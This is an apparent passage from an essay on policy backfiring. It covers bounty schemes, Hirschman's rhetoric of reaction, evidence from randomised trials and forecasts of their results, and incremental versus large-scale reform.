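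Vann's published interviews differ on whether the bounty led to the kills in the daily totals. On Dubner's programme, the producer credited the kills to hired exterminators, and Vann described the bounty as a later step. But in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview with Franceschini, Vann connected the hundreds of thousands of kills with the bounty. If the first version is right, we can learn little from the totals about how the bounty worked. *Cobra skin and rat tails*, a column in the Indian magazine The Week, says Hanoi had more rats when the scheme ended than when it began. That would mean the scheme backfired, but neither the column nor Vann's interviews give a count of living rats at either date. The sewers are a clearer example of an unanticipated effect, because engineers built them to protect health and they also gave the rats a home.

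In 2007, Fort Benning, an American army base, began paying $40 for each wild pig's tail. Rob Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher, estimated that there were about 1,000 pigs at the start. A year and a half later, hunters had claimed more than 1,000 kills, but his tracking data showed that the population had grown. He told Dubner's producer that some hunters had reported implausible numbers of kills, and local butchers described people asking to buy tails. The base had also given hunters leftover cafeteria food to use as bait, which fed many pigs that nobody shot. A drought was ending too, so the pigs would have had more to eat anyway. The bounty failed to reduce the population, but the food and the rain may have contributed more to its growth than the payments did.

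More stories like these would not show how often bounties fail. If governments make 10,000 rules and 1% backfire, an author who looks hard enough can find 100 failures, plenty for a book. If 30% backfire, there are 3,000 to choose from, but the book may look the same. Schemes that cause no trouble get much less attention. According to World History Connected's review of Vann's book, colonial Malaya also had rat bounties, and teachers there were still rewarding pupils for killing rats in 1926, but the review does not include the results.

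### Hirschman's three objections

Stories of backfiring are useful to anyone who opposes a reform. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988) examined the claim that reforms backfire, and his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* also examined two other standard objections. An opponent of a higher minimum wage, for example, can say that employers will hire fewer people, so the poor will be poorer (perversity). She can also say that prices will rise as fast as wages, so nothing will change (futility), or that the law will endanger something people already value, such as the freedom to agree their own terms (jeopardy).

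Hirschman argued that people make these objections far more often than the facts justify, though he did not claim that the objections are always wrong. He traced them through two centuries of attacks on the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state. He thought they appeal to people partly because they make the speaker look shrewd and the reformers naive. The objections can also conflict with each other. If society resists all attempts to change it, as people who make the futility argument believe, then a reform is unlikely to move it sharply in the wrong direction.

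Hirschman's critics had a good reply. The Mises Review, a libertarian journal, pointed out that someone who shares a reform's aims, such as reducing poverty, has almost no objection left except that it will fail or do damage. Haspel (2006) asked in the blog post *Jeopardy, Perversity, Futility* what arguments would be left if Hirschman ruled these out, and suggested that people may keep making them because they keep seeing reforms fail. A clichéd argument can still be correct, and Hirschman's history cannot show which of these arguments are.

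Under that reply, an opponent is entitled to say that a reform will backfire, but she still has to give evidence, as does a supporter who says it will work. In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) wants people to test all such claims. He has a stake in this because he helped to popularise "nudges", which steer people without forbidding anything or changing their economic incentives much. But he accepts that some nudges do nothing and that a few make the problem worse.

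One example comes from the law professors Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes. Many American employers enrol their workers in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out. More people join as a result, but the starting contribution is often only 3% of pay, and many never raise it. Suppose a firm has 100 workers on the same pay. If they have to sign up themselves, 50 join and save 7% each. With automatic enrolment, 90 stay in the plan. If 30 of them choose 7% and the rest stay at 3%, the workers save about 11% more in total than before. If only 15 choose 7%, they save about 6% less. So a critic and a supporter can agree on how people behave and still disagree on whether the policy backfires, until someone counts how many workers raise their contribution above 3%.

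### What happens in trials

Researchers who evaluate many programmes can estimate how often they fail better than people who collect stories. In a randomised trial, they assign people or places by lot to get the programme or go without it, then compare the two groups. The American sociologist Peter Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules*, concluded from about 20 years of evaluations that the best guess for any large social programme was that it would have no effect. His "stainless steel law" held that the better the study, the more likely it was to find no effect, and his "zinc law" held that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated. He meant these laws half in jest, but if the zinc law is even partly true, his sample over-represents failures, as a collection of stories does.

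Megan Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, reached a similar conclusion about criminal justice after reviewing half a century of randomised trials. She found that most reforms had little lasting effect, and that those that worked in one place usually did not work as well elsewhere. She thinks people's circumstances pull them back towards the path they were already on. A man who takes a short course in prison, for example, still comes home to the same friends and the same lack of work.

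Critics objected that Stevenson gave too little weight to good non-randomised studies, such as those that compare places before and after a change in the law. Some randomised trials have also found large effects. In New York City, researchers randomly chose which public housing developments would get bright temporary lights, and estimated that the lights reduced serious outdoor crime at night by at least 36%. One success does not refute Stevenson's claim, because it is about most reforms, and she limits it to modest, easily tested programmes.

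A trial may also find no effect because it is too small to detect one. Suppose 40% of released prisoners reoffend, and a course cuts this to 36%. A trial with 400 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. The rest of the time, the result would be recorded as a disappointment even though the course worked.

In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (2019), Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis examined 141 trials commissioned by two funders in Britain and the United States, with more than 1.2 million pupils. The average programme raised results by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to just above it. The typical margin of error was about 0.15 either way, which left many trials unable to show whether a programme was useful, useless or slightly harmful.

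The best evidence on nudges comes from *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022), which covers every trial by two large American "nudge units", teams that test small changes for government agencies, such as rewording a letter. The 126 trials involved 23 million people, and no failures were left out. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, or 8%. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points, or 33%, so someone who had read only the journals would have expected an effect about six times too large. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, a problem that small trials made worse.

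So when programmes disappoint, they usually seem to have little or no effect rather than do harm. Averages alone cannot show this, because the average would also be zero if half of all programmes helped and half did equal damage. But the averages for schools and nudges were slightly positive, which would be surprising if backfiring were normal.

Some programmes backfire in trials. From the 1970s, several American states took teenagers on prison visits to frighten them away from crime. Anthony Petrosino and his colleagues found nine randomised trials of such visits and concluded that teenagers who went were more likely to offend afterwards than those who did not. Some places kept running the visits after the results were known because they had seemed so obviously sensible.

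These trials are weaker evidence about rules with rewards or penalties attached. Nobody gains much by gaming a reworded letter, and a manager who knows that a pilot will end in six months has little reason to set up an elaborate way to game it. Most of the trials also measured only one or two results that the organisers had chosen in advance, so they could have missed harm elsewhere. Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of laws and targets and counted how many backfired.

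### Predicting the results

Trials also offer a fair test of foresight, because researchers can collect predictions before anyone knows the answer. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) paid people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes and gave different groups different reasons to try hard. Some earned more for each 100 presses, for example, while others earned money for charity. The researchers showed 208 academic experts the results for three groups and asked them to predict the results for another 15.

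The experts' average prediction was quite close, and more accurate than those of 96% of the individual experts. Senior and much-cited experts were no more accurate than others. The experts as a group predicted the size of the effects better than students or online workers, but were no better at putting the 15 groups in order. One of their larger mistakes was to expect something like a perverse effect. Many economists and psychologists believe that a tiny payment can discourage people who would otherwise work willingly. The experts predicted that people on very low pay would score about 1,650 points, not much above the 1,500 or so that unpaid people scored, but they scored nearly 1,900.

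*Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Otis, 2022) compared forecasts from 863 academics with the results of seven large trials of real programmes, including psychotherapy and job training, in Kenya, Jordan, Sweden and the United States. A typical expert correctly predicted which of two programmes would do more good 65% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time.

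Averaging forecasts, like averaging a job applicant's scores on several tests, helps when the errors are independent, because they then tend to cancel out. If the experts have all read the same exaggerated journal articles, their forecasts will all be too high, and asking more such experts will not help.

Forecasters have done much worse in "megastudies", which test many versions of a programme at once. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), by Katherine Milkman and her colleagues, reports a trial of 54 programmes to encourage more than 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits, but outside forecasters' predictions were almost unrelated to which ones worked best. The most successful programme offered a small reward for coming back after a missed workout. The next year a similar team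 tested 22 text messages reminding Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine. Neither experts nor lay people predicted the most effective message, which told customers that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

These results may be consistent with the more encouraging ones. The 22 messages were similar, and their effects differed by only a point or two. It is easier to predict that a reminder will help a little than to predict which reminder will help most. Legislators usually need to know whether a measure will help, though they may need to know which version will help most when they argue over details.

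DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), the broadest recent test, analysed more than 53,000 forecasts made on a public website for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found, though larger forecasts tended to go with larger effects. Academics did slightly better than other people, but specialists in a subject did no better than other academics. People who were more confident were less accurate, so a legislator should be wary of choosing an adviser for her certainty. In the study of nudge units, most forecasters also expected too much, but people who worked on nudges predicted the average effect almost exactly, perhaps because they regularly saw how similar trials turned out.

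Language models can also make such forecasts. Luke Hewitt and his colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which was at least as accurate as human forecasters. It did as well on experiments that were unpublished when its training ended, so its accuracy did not come just from having the results in its training data. It was less accurate on nine megastudies. Newer models are much more capable, so these figures may understate what models can do now. But most of the 70 experiments measured what people said right after reading something, which is much easier to predict than how employers will behave two years after a new law.

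All these forecasters, human or not, had help that rule-makers lack, because the researchers told them which result to predict. When officials set a target for new patients at English eye clinics, they had to think for themselves to ask whether it would increase missed follow-up appointments. An expert who was asked that question might well have guessed that it would.

### What to do with limited foresight

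People who agree that foresight is limited still draw very different conclusions about policy. Friedrich Hayek started from what planners cannot know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he gave the example of a tin shortage. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin, each in whatever way is cheapest. They don't need to know why tin is scarce, and no official could have gathered what they all know about their own workshops. Hayek concluded that governments should mostly make general rules, such as those on property and contracts, and let people pursue their own plans within them.

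This avoids much of the difficulty of stating goals and foreseeing effects. Someone writing contract law does not have to know what people want to buy or forecast what they will pay. Hayek also accepted rules that limited working hours or banned poisonous substances, so long as they applied to everyone alike. But someone still has to choose those rules, and general rules can have bad results too, as the statute on wills did in Elmer's case. Prices also work only where someone has to pay, and nobody charged the makers of refrigerants for damage to the ozone layer.

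In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued against redesigning a whole society at once, because if many things change together and life gets worse, nobody can tell which change caused it. He preferred to reform one institution at a time, so that reformers could find their mistakes and correct them. He also thought reformers should concentrate on relieving the worst suffering instead of trying to make people happy, since people agree more readily on what is intolerable than on what is ideal. These reforms could be fairly large, and his examples include health insurance.

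In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) argued that officials already make policy in small steps and are right to. They cannot rank their values in the abstract, but they can say which of two policies they prefer when both differ slightly from the present one. People can even agree on a policy when they want different things from it. In Lindblom's example, liberals in Congress supported more generous old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare state, while conservatives hoped it would reduce unions' demands for private pensions. His method suits people who have not settled what they want, because they can find out as they go. It works less well when the harm appears slowly, as it might at a clinic whose patients lose their sight over two years, or when people come to depend on a step and will not let anyone reverse it.

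Supporters of trials think small steps are not enough, because officials can misread the results. If waiting times fall after a reform, they may have been falling already. Donald Campbell, who proposed Campbell's law, argued in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that politicians should commit to solving a problem rather than to a particular solution, so that they could safely admit that a solution had failed. Mexico did something close to this in the late 1990s. It paid poor mothers whose children went to school and had health checks, starting with 320 villages chosen at random from 506. More children went to school in those villages, and the evidence helped the programme survive a change of government.

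A successful trial can still be a poor guide to what a policy will do on a larger scale. In the 1980s researchers in Tennessee found that young pupils learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes across the whole state from 1996 and suddenly needed thousands more teachers. Many of those it hired lacked experience or proper qualifications, which cancelled out part of the benefit. Tennessee's trial could not have revealed this problem because it had not used up the supply of good teachers. Similarly, the "ban the box" experiment studied how employers responded to a law in two places, so its results may not hold for a nationwide law.

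Some changes cannot be made in small steps. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right early one morning in September 1967, all vehicles had to switch at once, because moving only the lorries first would have caused collisions. A small step can also fail where a large one would succeed. If one town bans a polluting process, the factory may move to the next town, and people in the first town will conclude that bans do not work.

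Doing nothing also has unforeseen effects. Waits for surgery in Scotland grew while its government kept to milder methods than England's. Yet people who warn against a reform often compare its possible surprises with a present that they assume will stay the same. Hirschman also saw the opposite mistake, in which reformers insist that disaster will follow unless everyone acts at once. Both sides need to estimate what will happen without the reform.

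The response to chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants later found to threaten the ozone layer, shows how a large commitment can still leave room for correction. Chemists warned of the threat in 1974, but manufacturers kept producing the gases for years, and every year of delay added to the damage. Testing limits in one country would have been of little use, since the gases spread around the world. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve production and to meet again as the evidence came in. By 1990 they had decided to end production altogether. Many firms switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.
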